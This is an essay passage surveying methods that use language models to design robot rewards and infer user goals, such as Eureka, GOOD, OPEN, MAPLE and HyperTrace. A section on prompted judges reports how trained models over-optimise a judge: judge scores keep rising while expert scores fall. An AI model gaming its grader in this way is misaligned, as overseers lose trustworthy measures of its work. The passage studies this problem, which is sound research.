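Suppose a designer used Eureka for the tidying robot and let F measure cleared surfaces. In the first batch, GPT-4 might well write a program that protects sentimental objects. The policy trained on it would leave the concert ticket on the table and score a little lower on F than the other policies, so Eureka would discard the program even though it matched what the designer wanted.

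In one version of the humanoid experiment, Ma, Liang and colleagues replaced the automatic record with a person's written comments on how the robot moved. The resulting runner was slower, so it did worse on F. But when 20 people who had not worked on the project compared videos of the two runners, a large majority preferred the slower one, which had a safer and more stable gait.

Recent systems have followed both routes. Some still use a success measure supplied by the designer and improve the search. *RDA* (2026) has a model examine footage of the trained robot to diagnose failures, whereas Eureka uses only numerical feedback. RDA's prompt also includes the success condition. *R^2E* (2026) assigns different roles to the model's parallel attempts, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses pieces of earlier rewards. The survey *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a recent finding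 that feedback as coarse as a success rate produces policies that reach the goal but ignore the instruction.

Other researchers have also let a model define how success is measured. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has the model devise its own performance metrics from a description of the task. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), a baseline modelled on Eureka uses GPT-6 Astra to build the simulated environment and the evaluator before the reward search begins.

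Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used no task score because good racing is hard to put into a formula. A language model writes the rewards, and a second model that can interpret video compares the trained drivers in pairs. A Bradley-Terry model ranks the drivers from these judgements, and a person comments on the winner. Training a driver takes a lot of computation, so the system first checks how well new reward programs agree with the stored judgements. The agreement score runs from −1 to 1, with agreement on 80% of pairs giving 0.6, and only the best-scoring programs are used for training. The researchers claim that the resulting drivers are competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent trained with a reward that experts had refined by hand. One of the paper's authors wrote all the human comments.

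Without F, the designer's idea of success no longer limits the search, so a reward that protects keepsakes could survive. But removing F also removes the check on the language model. If the model that writes the rewards and the model that judges the results are wrong in the same way about what the user wants, only the user's comments can correct the error.

### Letting rankings set the numbers

Zeng and colleagues based their method on the observation that language models are poor at choosing exact numbers but fairly good at telling which of two outcomes is better. GPT-4 breaks a task into steps, lists dos and don'ts for each, and writes a reward function with every number left adjustable. This fixes the form of the reward, and the numbers, θ, start with a uniform prior over a permitted range.

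A policy then trains on the current reward for a while. The system takes a handful of its attempts, describes each by the feature values at its last moment, and asks GPT-4 to rank them. The current reward function ranks the same attempts. Where the rankings disagree, GPT-4's counts as correct, and the system also includes an equal number of pairs on which they agree, so that fixing one mistake doesn't undo what already works. Then it applies Bayes' rule:

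$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{(i,j) \in D} \frac{e^{\beta R_\theta(i)}}{e^{\beta R_\theta(i)} + e^{\beta R_\theta(j)}}$$

In each pair (i, j), GPT-4 ranked attempt i above attempt j, and β measures how reliable its rankings are. This is the logit choice model from the first section, with GPT-4 making the choices instead of a person.

In a drawer-opening task, for example, the first reward function gave too much weight to touching the handle and too little to pulling it. The robot learned to hold the handle and stay still, because pulling risked losing its grip. GPT-4 ranked attempts with longer pulls higher, and the updates increased the weight on pulling until the robot opened the drawer.

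When the rankings agree but the robot still fails, GPT-4 suggests which number to change, and the system uses only whether the change is up or down. In a task where a robot pushes a chair, policies trained on GPT-4's original reward succeeded 69% of the time. Rankings alone raised this to 74%, suggested changes alone to 76%, and the two together to 84%. The expert-written reward peaked at 35%. On the other five tasks in that simulator, the method came close to the expert rewards.

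The paper also reports large wins over Eureka, including 100% success against 0% at pushing a door. These results are hard to trust because the Eureka runs trained each policy for only 5 epochs before revising the reward, although these tasks often need hundreds or thousands of epochs before any progress shows.

This method looks the most like the Bayesian learner of the first section, but all its evidence comes from GPT-4, which also proposed the reward. More rankings make θ agree better with GPT-4's judgement of a good attempt, and the paper assumes that this judgement matches a human's. That is probably fine for opening a door, but if the task were deciding what to throw away, the updates would make the robot more confident without giving it any information about its owner. The method also still partly depends on the designer's measure of success, since the success rate determines when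 the process stops and when GPT-4 is asked for changes.

### One reward or many

All of these methods end with a single reward. Kwon's judge uses one fixed prompt, Yu's system uses one set of weights, and Eureka selects one winning reward function. Even Zeng's method, which computes a posterior over θ, picks one value from it to train the next policy.

The lost uncertainty can change what an agent should do. Suppose throwing away the concert ticket is worth 1 to an owner who wants clear space, −10 to one who wants keepsakes kept, and −2 to one who wants nothing disturbed, while leaving it alone is worth 0. A robot with only the most likely reward, "clear space", throws the ticket away. With the earlier weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected value of throwing it away is 0.7 − 2 − 0.2 = −1.5, so a robot that keeps all three rewards leaves it alone. The robot with one reward also has no weights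 to update when the owner takes the ticket back out of the bin.

Kwon and colleagues suggested replacing the model's yes-or-no answer with the probability it gives to each word. This would make the reward finer-grained, which could help a robot choose an action. But a single number such as 0.7 doesn't show which hypotheses it is based on, so the robot can't use its owner's reaction to make some of them more probable and others less.

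Eureka samples 16 reward programs independently from one prompt. These programs could be used to estimate a prior, because they are a sample from GPT-4's distribution over reward programs. If, of 20 programs for the tidying robot, 14 rewarded only clear space, 4 protected keepsakes and 2 penalised moving anything, the counts would give the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Rare hypotheses need larger samples. A hypothesis that the model writes 5% of the time has a 44% chance (0.95^16) of being missing from a batch of 16, but only a 0.6% chance of being missing from a batch of 100.

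Counting programs also has problems. Two programs may differ only in how steeply a reward rises, which matters for training but has nothing to do with what the owner wants. Their scales are arbitrary, so the program with the largest numbers dominates a simple average. None of these studies checked whether the share of programs that express a wish matches the share of people who have it. Their benchmarks couldn't have shown this, because a task like "open the cabinet door" leaves no doubt about what the person wants. An agent that needs to weight possible wishes can instead prompt the model for explicit goals and assign a probability to each, as some conversational systems do.

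### Optimising hard against a prompted judge

Kwon's results with prompted judges are encouraging, but the games were small. In the Ultimatum Game the agent can only accept or reject, so it has few ways to get undeserved approval from the judge, far fewer than a language model has when writing a thousand words.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in two settings. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for experiments in AI alignment research. In both settings, a prompted copy of the model being trained graded the outputs. Ye and Benton used a stronger model in place of a human expert and treated its scores as the ground truth.

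Training models directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. When trained on the prompted judge's scores instead, the models over-optimised. The judge's scores kept rising, but the expert's scores rose at first and then fell, typically within a few hundred steps. At the best checkpoint before the fall, training on the judge's scores had raised the expert's scores by only about 3 points for stories and 7 for plans, which is 8% and 39% of the gains from training on the expert's scores. Finding that checkpoint required regular grading by the expert, so a system without an expert would probably do worse.

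The first steps help because the judge and the expert broadly agree. A training step makes an answer more likely in proportion to its advantage A, the amount by which the judge scores it above the average for that prompt. To a first approximation, the expert's average score then changes by

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{judge}}\big]$$

where η is the step size. If the two graders' scores correlate positively, the expert's average should rise. But the expectation is over the answers that the model writes now. Training moves the model towards answers that the judge overrates, and the correlation falls as it does so. A judge that agrees well with people on ordinary behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to the unusual behaviour that hard optimisation turns up.

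Better prompts helped only a little. Ye and Benton had the expert model write rubrics (explicit grading instructions) from a few graded answers. Several training methods from 2025 and 2026 similarly use rubrics to guide a model's grading. For stories, rubrics raised the recovered share to 35%, almost all of it in the first round. Later rubrics based on new feedback did not restore the agreement between judge and expert to its original level. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the original prompt.

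Retraining the judge on the expert's written feedback worked much better. For stories, it recovered about 80% of the gain with a twentieth of the expert grading that direct training needed, and the full gain with a third. For research plans, it recovered the full gain with a tenth. When the judge learned only from the expert's numerical scores, over-optimisation began within 200 steps.

These results come from two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. The "expert" was a language model, and a real person's judgment might be easier or harder to approximate. Direct training on the expert's scores eventually made the learning model's answers repetitive, and the researchers had to stop the training manually. The better result for Haiku may mean that stronger models are more robust judges, but the task was also different.

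The rubric experiments already averaged over the three best rubrics and several gradings of each answer, but this variety was not enough to prevent over-optimisation. The same underlying model produced all the gradings and presumably made many of the same mistakes under each rubric. For the tidying robot, using three prompts is no safer than using one if the model scores a blanket over the mess as a tidy room under all three.

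## A language model that lists and weights candidate goals during a conversation

Someone who asks a shopping assistant for help with a birthday cake may need it to be gluten-free or big enough for twelve. No program can score every goal that a sentence could express, so in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma and colleagues built GOOD ("Goals from Open-ended Dialogue"), which uses a language model to keep a short list of goals in plain English and revise it as the user talks. People may infer goals in a similar way. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* models human observers as proposing a few candidate goals and then filtering them by Bayes' rule.

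### One round of conversation

GOOD's list starts with a single entry, "Unspecified", which stands for a person with no stated goal. Each round then has five steps:

1. The agent asks a question and the user answers freely.
2. For each goal on the list, a language model plays a person who has that goal. The system records how probable the user's actual words are in that role.
3. If "Unspecified" scores highest, a language model proposes new goals, based on the current list and the conversation.
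4. A language model picks out goals to remove because they are irrelevant or unsafe. Goals that have scored lowest for several rounds also go.
5. The system scores the revised list again and gives the top few goals to a planner, which chooses actions. If "Unspecified" is still on top, the agent does nothing.

For the score in step 2, let u be the user's answer, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) w₁ to wₙ, and let h be the conversation so far. Then

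$$\log P(u \mid g, h) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{LM}}(w_k \mid g, h, w_{<k})$$

In the paper's example, the list contains "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles". A person who wants cocoa is more likely to ask for something sweet than a person who wants noodles. But if the user asks for something refreshing, neither goal fits well. A person with no particular goal is more likely to make that request than a person with either listed goal, so GOOD searches for new goals.

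This calculation requires a model that outputs the probability of text it did not write. Ma and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, for scoring, and GPT-4o-mini for the conversation and planning.

Bayes' rule also needs a prior over the goals. The paper's equation includes one, but its algorithm gives every goal on the list equal weight before scoring and carries no weights over from one round to the next. Anything the language model has learned about people's usual goals therefore enters the prior only through the goals it proposes. At the cold start, the list contains only "Unspecified", so GOOD has no hypotheses about the user until the user speaks.

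### Whether keeping a list helps

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on ten simulated shoppers and five simulated users of a household robot. GPT-4o-mini played the users from written profiles, such as a shopper with a gluten allergy who wants a chocolate cake, or someone who wants their valuables moved to a safe. Conversations ran for up to 20 rounds. For comparison, they also tested a cut-down version that kept no list of goals and chose actions from the transcript, and another that kept the list but had a language model just name the most likely goal.

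GOOD clearly beat the version that named a goal directly, so the role-played likelihoods helped. It did not clearly beat the version with no goals. Language-model judges preferred GOOD's shopping baskets, but human raters' scores showed no significant difference, and neither group's scores differed significantly on the robot tasks. Each profile had only one run. Still, an explicit list lets the owner see which goals the agent has inferred, which a transcript does not.

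A separate test of the scoring step only required models to recognise a paraphrase, which is easier than inferring a goal from "I'd like something refreshing". The test used multiple-choice questions with five answers and four rephrasings of each, making 20 "goals", and the text being scored was the correct answer itself. The 8B model gave the highest score to a rephrasing of the correct answer 94.4% of the time, while a larger 70B model did so 88.3% of the time.

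Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, replaced the role-play with pairwise judgements, in which a language model reads the transcript and picks the likelier of two sets of goals. They also added two coding tasks. In every domain, at least one configuration of the new version of GOOD matched or beat agents that worked from the transcript or a summary of it. However, they tried seven configurations of GOOD and gave the comparison agents only one choice of model, so reporting the best of the seven favours GOOD.

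### What an open list repairs

The tidying robot with the designer's list could never learn that its owner wanted to keep keepsakes, because that hypothesis had zero weight. A robot using GOOD might hear its owner say, "That's from our first concert." Neither a person who wants clear space nor one who wants nothing disturbed is especially likely to say this. If "Unspecified" gets the most weight, a language model will probably propose "keep keepsakes", adding the missing goal to the list.

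But suppose the owner only says, "Put that back, please." Someone who wants nothing disturbed would say the same thing. "Disturb nothing" then scores higher than "Unspecified", so GOOD does not propose another goal, and the robot draws the same wrong conclusion as the designer's robot. GOOD looks for a missing goal only when the listed goals explain the user's words badly, and a wrong goal can explain them well. Removing a goal can also make it go missing again, since it then has zero weight until a model happens to propose it again.

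The 2025 paper by Ma and colleagues shows that accuracy depends heavily on which candidates are listed. It used 30 multiple-choice questions with five answers each. When the candidates always included rephrasings of the correct answer, pairwise judgement chose correctly every time, while simpler prompts were right 56% to 63% of the time. When a language model had to write ten candidates from the question alone, pairwise judgement fell to 33%, about the same as every other method. These questions have a single right answer, so the 33% is not an estimate of how often a model would list a person's real goal. But the result shows that excellent weighting helps little when the right candidate is missing. For the same reason, the second study in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* gives every model the same hypotheses, which separates errors in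 weighting from errors in listing.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between open goals and a designer-listed set. In 967 simulated runs, a person stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", then cooked one of 30 recipes with a robot taking every other step. The researchers tested GOOD and their own system, BALI, with open goals and again with the full list of 30 recipes. BALI also uses the cook's actions as evidence and plans several steps ahead. It can ask questions too, but the figures here are from runs in which it didn't.

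| | GOOD, open goals | GOOD, 30 recipes | BALI, open goals | BALI, 30 recipes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnecessary steps per run | 13.4 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Top guess correct | 57% | 49% | 58% | 63% |
| Correct goal in top three | 90% | 82% | 98% | 89% |

The list of recipes cut unnecessary steps by more than half for both systems, in a task that takes about 23 steps. Yet GOOD identified the goal less often with the list than without it. The 30 recipes may include many near-duplicates that are hard to tell apart, while GOOD may have fewer candidates to compare without the list. If so, the drop in steps may come from the planner, which can do more with a definite recipe than with a vague goal.

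This was also the best possible case for a designer, because the list contained every recipe the simulated cook might make. Ghose and colleagues did not test a list with recipes missing, the situation GOOD was built for.

### Goals that join the list late

When a language model adds a goal in the middle of a conversation, the user has already provided evidence about it. After t remarks, Bayes' rule gives

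$$P(g \mid u_1, \dots, u_t) \propto P(g) \prod_{s=1}^{t} P(u_s \mid g, u_1, \dots, u_{s-1})$$

Every goal needs a factor for every remark, including the remarks that came before anyone thought of the goal. Suppose the robot's owner says, "That's from our first concert," and then, "The rest can go." Only then does "keep keepsakes" join the list. With equal prior weights and some invented likelihoods:

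| | Clear space | Keep keepsakes | Disturb nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood of the first remark | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of the second remark | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Weight from the second remark alone | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Weight from both remarks | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

The original GOOD rescores the list after changing it, but it scores only the latest remark. Earlier remarks stay in the prompt as context to help the model predict the user's next words, but they no longer count for or against a goal. In this example, the robot would go back to clearing everything away, although the owner had just explained why the ticket mattered.

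The 2025 version avoids this because its pairwise judgements use the whole transcript. REVOIR, from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), also avoids it by having a language model score how well each hypothesis fits the entire conversation. *BED-LLM* (2025) samples new hypotheses and then filters out those that conflict with the history. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) adds a hypothesis when the existing ones fit badly, rescores them all and drops the weakest, but it bases the scores only on the newest reply.

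Other systems borrow from sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that updates a set of weighted guesses over time. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to track what someone is thinking. The method extends each guess to cover the latest moment and reweights it by how well it predicts the new data. It then copies guesses with high weights, drops those with low weights, and may vary the copies.

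*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to five hypotheses about a user's preferences. A language model revises or replaces each hypothesis when new evidence arrives, and under the paper's update rule, the new wording starts with the old one's weight. This makes sense if the user's preference has changed, because the old wording was right at the time. But if the old wording was wrong all along, the new one starts with a weight that was calculated for a different hypothesis.

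A late goal's weight isn't trustworthy even after full rescoring, because a model that has seen the evidence can write a hypothesis to fit it, such as "wants this concert ticket kept and crisp packets thrown away". This hypothesis predicts both earlier events better than "keep keepsakes" does, but it has no implications for the baby shoes. A prior that favours general hypotheses would lower its weight, whereas GOOD gives all hypotheses equal prior weight. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), which has a language model guess hidden rules instead of goals, uses a prior that favours shorter or simpler hypotheses.

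### How far one remark should move the weights

GOOD adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, while the emotional-support system averages them. Suppose a reply has 20 tokens, each with a log-probability 0.2 higher under one goal than under another. If the two goals start out equally likely, adding makes the first goal 98% likely, while averaging makes it 55% likely.

The sum is correct if the model's probabilities are correct. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that these probabilities often depend on irrelevant details such as typos and the length of the text, so REVOIR has the model state a score in words. *Where and What* (2026) keeps the role-play and compares how probable the user's words would be if the user liked an item with how probable they would be if the user disliked it. In *CA-BED* (2026), a language model writes its likelihoods as numbers, and the system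 pulls them towards a uniform value so that one misread answer can't eliminate the true hypothesis.

The 2025 version of GOOD has a different problem. It counts each goal set's wins and losses in the pairwise judgements, and treats the set as certain enough to act on if its estimated win rate is at least 85% with low variance. Both tallies start at one and each win adds two, so three wins and no losses give 7/(7 + 1), or 87.5%. This win rate estimates how often the set beats the others on the list, not how likely it is to be what the user wants, so a mediocre guess among bad ones can pass the threshold without further input from the user.

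### When one model does every job

In these systems, the same language model may propose the goals, weight them and judge the results, so one error can affect all three steps. A model that underestimates how much people care about old concert tickets may fail to propose "keep keepsakes". If a designer adds the goal by hand, the model may still give it too little weight, because it might expect people with that goal to talk about memories and assign a low probability to a curt "not that one". As a judge, it may then give full marks for clearing the table, tickets included. Three checks that each miss a problem 20% of the time would all miss it in 0.8% of cases if their errors were independent, but in as many as 20% if the errors had the same cause.

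The user's words are evidence from outside the model, so they can correct a bad list of goals or bad starting weights. They can't reliably correct bad likelihoods, the model's estimates of what a person with a given goal would say, because the system uses those estimates to interpret the user's words. One model can therefore reasonably propose and weight goals if its likelihoods have passed a test against real people, but it should not also grade the outcome.

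Simulated users make for a weak test. In GOOD's experiments, a language model received a profile and produced a shopper's words, while the scoring step assumed that the words came from a language model with a goal in its prompt. Real shoppers fit that assumption less well. The shopping results may also show some bias in the judge, since language-model judges found an advantage over the version without goals that human raters did not. (There were only 13 human raters, though, and they may have missed a small difference.)

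Later experiments separate the roles to some extent. For *BED-LLM*'s film-preference test, OpenAI's o3 wrote 200 user profiles from real people's film ratings, and the model asking the questions had no access to these profiles. In REVOIR, one model proposes hypotheses, scores them and generates possible user replies, but a separate simulator plays the user in the tests. In 72 of 89 question-answering cases, human annotators agreed with the simulator about whether to accept an answer. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, because they are trained on much of the same text.

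In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions. Without example users in the prompt, REVOIR satisfied about 50%. REVOIR differs from the fine-tuned model both in how it tracks preferences and in how it decides to ask, so the gain may not come from the weighted hypotheses.

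### Predicting real people's choices

*HyperTrace* has the best controlled comparison, because it used choices that real people had made between chatbot answers in PRISM, a dataset with participants born in 75 countries. After each choice, a language model scores every candidate answer under each of the five hypotheses. The logit choice model turns the scores into probabilities, which update the weights. The system skips turns that reveal little about preferences, such as greetings, and this excluded about half of all turns. It also stores hypotheses between sessions, labelled by topic.

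The test covered 50 users with more than 20 turns each. From the 20th turn on, HyperTrace predicted 61.4% of choices correctly. The runner-up, Dynamic Cheatsheet, which summarizes the user's preferences in at most ten bullet points, predicted 54.4% correctly with the same model, GPT-5. On a second dataset, with simulated users, HyperTrace got 37.7% and Dynamic Cheatsheet got 30.4%.

Much of the advantage seems to come from parts of the system other than the hypotheses. With the five weighted hypotheses but no long-term store, accuracy fell to 54.9%, about the same as the summary. When the system stopped skipping uninformative turns, accuracy fell to 50.5%. A model made the predictions from a profile written from the hypotheses, and Shen and colleagues scored them by accuracy, so the results don't show whether the weights are calibrated.

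The improvement also took time to appear. Subtracting the reported gains since the first turn gives a starting accuracy of about 39% for HyperTrace and 41% for the summary, a difference of one person among 50 users. HyperTrace's weighted hypotheses therefore gave it no measurable advantage before it had received any choices.

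## Language models that name what matters to a person: OPEN, MAPLE and QuickLAP

GOOD uses a language model both to propose goals and to weigh them. OPEN, MAPLE and QuickLAP leave the weighing to a Bayesian learner. Each scores an option by a weighted sum of features, θ·φ, and the learner tracks how uncertain the weights θ are. The language model either names the features or turns a person's words into numbers for the learner. Later evidence can correct only some of what the language model contributes.

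### OPEN: a list of topics from GPT-4

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) built OPEN ("Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language") and tested it on news recommendation. GPT-4 gets a description of the task, then lists and ranks ten topics that might affect which articles someone reads, such as politics, sport, food and science. The ranking sets the prior. The prior for the weight of topic i is a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread proportional to 1.2 − 0.12i. Topics near the top of the list may therefore strongly attract or put off the reader, while those near the bottom probably matter little.

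Every curve is centred on zero, so the prior treats a reader as equally likely to like or dislike politics. The prompt asks GPT-4 to order the topics by how likely they are to interest people, but OPEN uses the order only to set the spreads. Before the reader's first answer, OPEN gives each article in any pair a 50% chance of being the reader's choice, so at that point GPT-4 helps it decide what to ask but not what to recommend.

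### Choosing one question

OPEN asks people to choose between two kinds of article, each covering two topics. Ten topics make 45 pairs and therefore 990 possible questions. OPEN picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about θ:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[\theta \mid q, y] = H[y \mid q] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[y \mid q, \theta]$$

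Here q is the question, y is the answer, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss. The right-hand form is easier to compute. It is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the person's weights.

OPEN represents its uncertainty with a sample of imaginary readers, or personas, each with a full set of weights. Suppose there are only four, all equally likely, with these invented weights for politics, science, sport and food:

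| Persona's weights | Chance of choosing politics and science over sport and food | Chance of choosing politics and sport over science and food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 1, 2, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected information gain | 0.72 bits | 0.16 bits |

OPEN can't predict the answer to either question, but it would learn much more from the first. All four personas have a clear preference on that question, so the answer separates the first two from the last two. Every persona is fairly undecided on the second question, so much of the answer would be noise.

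If the reader chooses politics and science, the probability of each of the first two personas rises from 0.25 to 0.48, and that of each of the others falls to 0.02. GPT-4 words the question and invents two sample articles, perhaps one on a vote about river pollution and one on what marathon runners eat. After each answer, OPEN fits a new bell curve to the reweighted personas and draws new personas from it, which can have weights that none of the original ones had.

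Later systems apply the same principle differently. In *BED-LLM*, the language model itself supplies the probabilities. Questions chosen by expected information gain led to better-rated film recommendations than questions chosen by entropy alone. *VISTA* (2026) scores a question by what it should reveal about the person's answers to a set of target questions, rather than about the weights. Some weights may have little effect on those answers, such as a reader's dislike of sport when none of the available articles are about sport.

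### What the OPEN study compared

Handa and colleagues recruited 255 people in the United States and assigned 39 to 48 of them to each of six set-ups. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then made 15 choices between pairs of *New York Times* articles based on the headline and opening. The researchers checked how well each set-up predicted these choices.

The questions were OPEN's comparisons, comparisons written by GPT-4, or open-ended questions from GPT-4. In one set-up, participants saw OPEN's comparisons as raw lists of feature values and had to interpret them. The predictions came either from OPEN's learned weights or from GPT-4 given the transcript. The score added up the gain in accuracy over the conversation, so it favored methods that learned early.

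OPEN's questions combined with OPEN's predictions scored highest. For the same questions, OPEN's learned weights predicted choices better than GPT-4 did from the transcript. When OPEN made the predictions, its own questions worked better than GPT-4's comparisons, and the raw feature lists did significantly worse. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than comparisons. OPEN may therefore lose information by asking only for a choice between A and B, but its learner can't use free-form answers.

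These results support tracking the weights explicitly and choosing questions by calculation. They provide much less evidence about GPT-4 as a source of priors. The score subtracts the accuracy before the first answer, and no set-up replaced GPT-4's topics with a designer's list or its ranking with equal spreads. Every participant also judged the same 30 articles.

Participants also ranked the ten topics themselves, and predictions based on those rankings were worse than OPEN's. Predictions based only on the order of OPEN's final weights, ignoring their sizes, were also worse. A ranking leaves out how much each topic matters, and GPT-4 contributes only a ranking to the starting weights.

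### How quickly answers can correct the ranking

A reader's answers can in principle overturn GPT-4's ranking, because any topic with a nonzero spread can end up with a large weight, but in practice this may take a great many answers. Suppose the base spread is 1 and the numbering starts at zero, so that the spreads run from 1.2 for the top topic down to 0.12 for the last. The prior then contributes a precision (one over the variance) of 0.7 to the top topic's weight and 69 to the last one's. Under the logit model, each comparison adds at most 0.25. Matching the prior's precision therefore takes at least about three answers for the top topic and about 280 for the last, which is far more than anyone gives in five minutes.

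The ranking also affects which questions OPEN asks. If the personas hardly differ on a topic, asking about it has little expected information gain, so OPEN rarely collects evidence that could show GPT-4 was wrong. If the numbering in the formula starts at one, the tenth topic has no spread, and its weight stays at zero whatever the reader answers.

The answers also don't correct mistakes in how GPT-4 scores the articles. To make a prediction, OPEN has GPT-4 give each article a value for each topic. If GPT-4 classes a story about a film as politics, OPEN applies the reader's politics weight to it, so the prediction can be wrong even if that weight is accurate.

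### MAPLE: explanations in route planning

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) divides these jobs between the designers, who fix the list of features, and the language model, which estimates the weights from what the person says. In the main test, a planner scores driving routes on ten concepts, including time, safety, scenery and nearby charging stations.

A choice between two routes rarely reveals its reason. Someone who picks a route that is both safer and prettier may care about only one of these. If they add that the children are in the car, safety becomes the likelier reason. MAPLE combines the comparisons C with everything the person has said, L:

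$$P(\theta \mid C, L) \propto P(C \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid L)$$

The first factor is the Bradley-Terry model, and it changes with each new comparison. For the second factor, which changes with each new explanation, a language model reads the instructions and explanations and guesses the weights several times. A candidate θ becomes exponentially less likely as its average distance from these guesses grows.

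Candidates far from the language model's guesses have low but nonzero probability, so enough comparisons can outweigh those guesses. Mahmud and colleagues also tried a version in which the model gives a permitted range for each weight and everything outside it has probability zero. If the model translated "we're in no hurry" into a weight on time between 0 and 0.1, and the true weight was 0.2, no number of comparisons could correct the error. The version without hard limits did better on both of the paper's benchmarks.

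Both benchmarks used simulated people. The routing test drew on real road maps, with 50 sets of clear instructions and 50 in everyday language, such as a family planning a weekend drive in the country. The simulated driver sometimes added what kind of car it was. In the second benchmark, HomeGrid, a robot did household tasks in a small grid world, with concepts such as keeping plates off the floor, and the simulated person named the concept that mattered most to each choice. The baseline, B-REX, is a Bayesian learner that uses comparisons but no language. With everyday instructions and five comparisons, the results were:

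| | Routing: accuracy | Routing: extra cost | HomeGrid: accuracy | HomeGrid: extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-REX | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| MAPLE, Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| MAPLE, GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| MAPLE, GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 3.90 |
| MAPLE, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| MAPLE, Mistral Large 2 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

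Accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons that the system predicted correctly. Extra cost is how much worse the system's chosen behaviour scored under the true weights than the best possible behaviour.

Language helped in every case except GPT-4o-mini in HomeGrid. That model inferred badly wrong weights from some instructions, and five comparisons were too few to correct them. Its predictions were about as accurate as the baseline's, but its behaviour had nearly three times the cost. A planner picks the option with the highest score, so it can pick one whose score is wrongly high, even if the same error seldom affects comparisons between ordinary options.

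As comparisons accumulated in the routing test, B-REX's accuracy approached MAPLE's, but the direction of MAPLE's weight vector hardly changed. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that language almost fully determines the direction and that comparisons mainly adjust the vector's length. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a longer vector predicts the same choices with higher probability, so a change in length should affect log-loss, which they did not report. Another possible explanation is that the comparisons could not change the direction because the language model's guesses were weighted too heavily.

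### Questions that people can answer

A question with a high uncertainty score is useless if the person can't answer it. MAPLE therefore ranks its possible questions from highest to lowest uncertainty and checks each in turn with a language model, which judges whether this person could answer it, given what they have said about earlier questions. MAPLE then asks the person the first question that passes.

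The simulated driver could answer about 64% of all routing questions but only 43% of those that MAPLE chose without this filter. The scoring rule probably explains the drop. For each candidate θ, it takes the probability of the less likely answer, then averages over the candidates. In the example with four personas, the first question scores 0.05 and the second 0.27, so the rule selects the second, on which every persona is undecided. Expected information gain selects the first, and it already avoids many questions that would leave people undecided.

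With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the filter, the share of answerable questions rose from 43% to 58%. This is close to what Bayes' rule predicts. Gemini passed 72% of answerable questions and 38% of unanswerable ones, so the share of answerable questions among those that pass should be

$$\frac{0.43 \times 0.72}{0.43 \times 0.72 + 0.57 \times 0.38} = 0.59$$

The filter helps only if the model passes answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. Mistral-7B passed 65% of answerable questions and 70% of unanswerable ones, which is slightly worse than no filter. In HomeGrid, only about a fifth of the high-scoring questions were answerable, and the filter added only two or three answers over 30 questions. A fixed rule about near-ties determined when the simulated person was stuck, so these results don't show that the filter can identify what a real person finds hard.

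### QuickLAP: a push and a remark

A driver who steers away from a traffic cone also changes the car's position in its lane and its distance from puddles and other cars. The robot can't tell from the steering which of these the driver wanted. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, combine the correction with whatever the driver says at the time, such as "Stay away!" GPT-4o reads the remark together with the feature changes that the correction caused, and returns three things for each feature i:

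- A mask r, which is 1 if the remark concerns this feature and 0 if it doesn't.
- A proposed shift μ in the feature's weight.
- A confidence m between 0 and 1.

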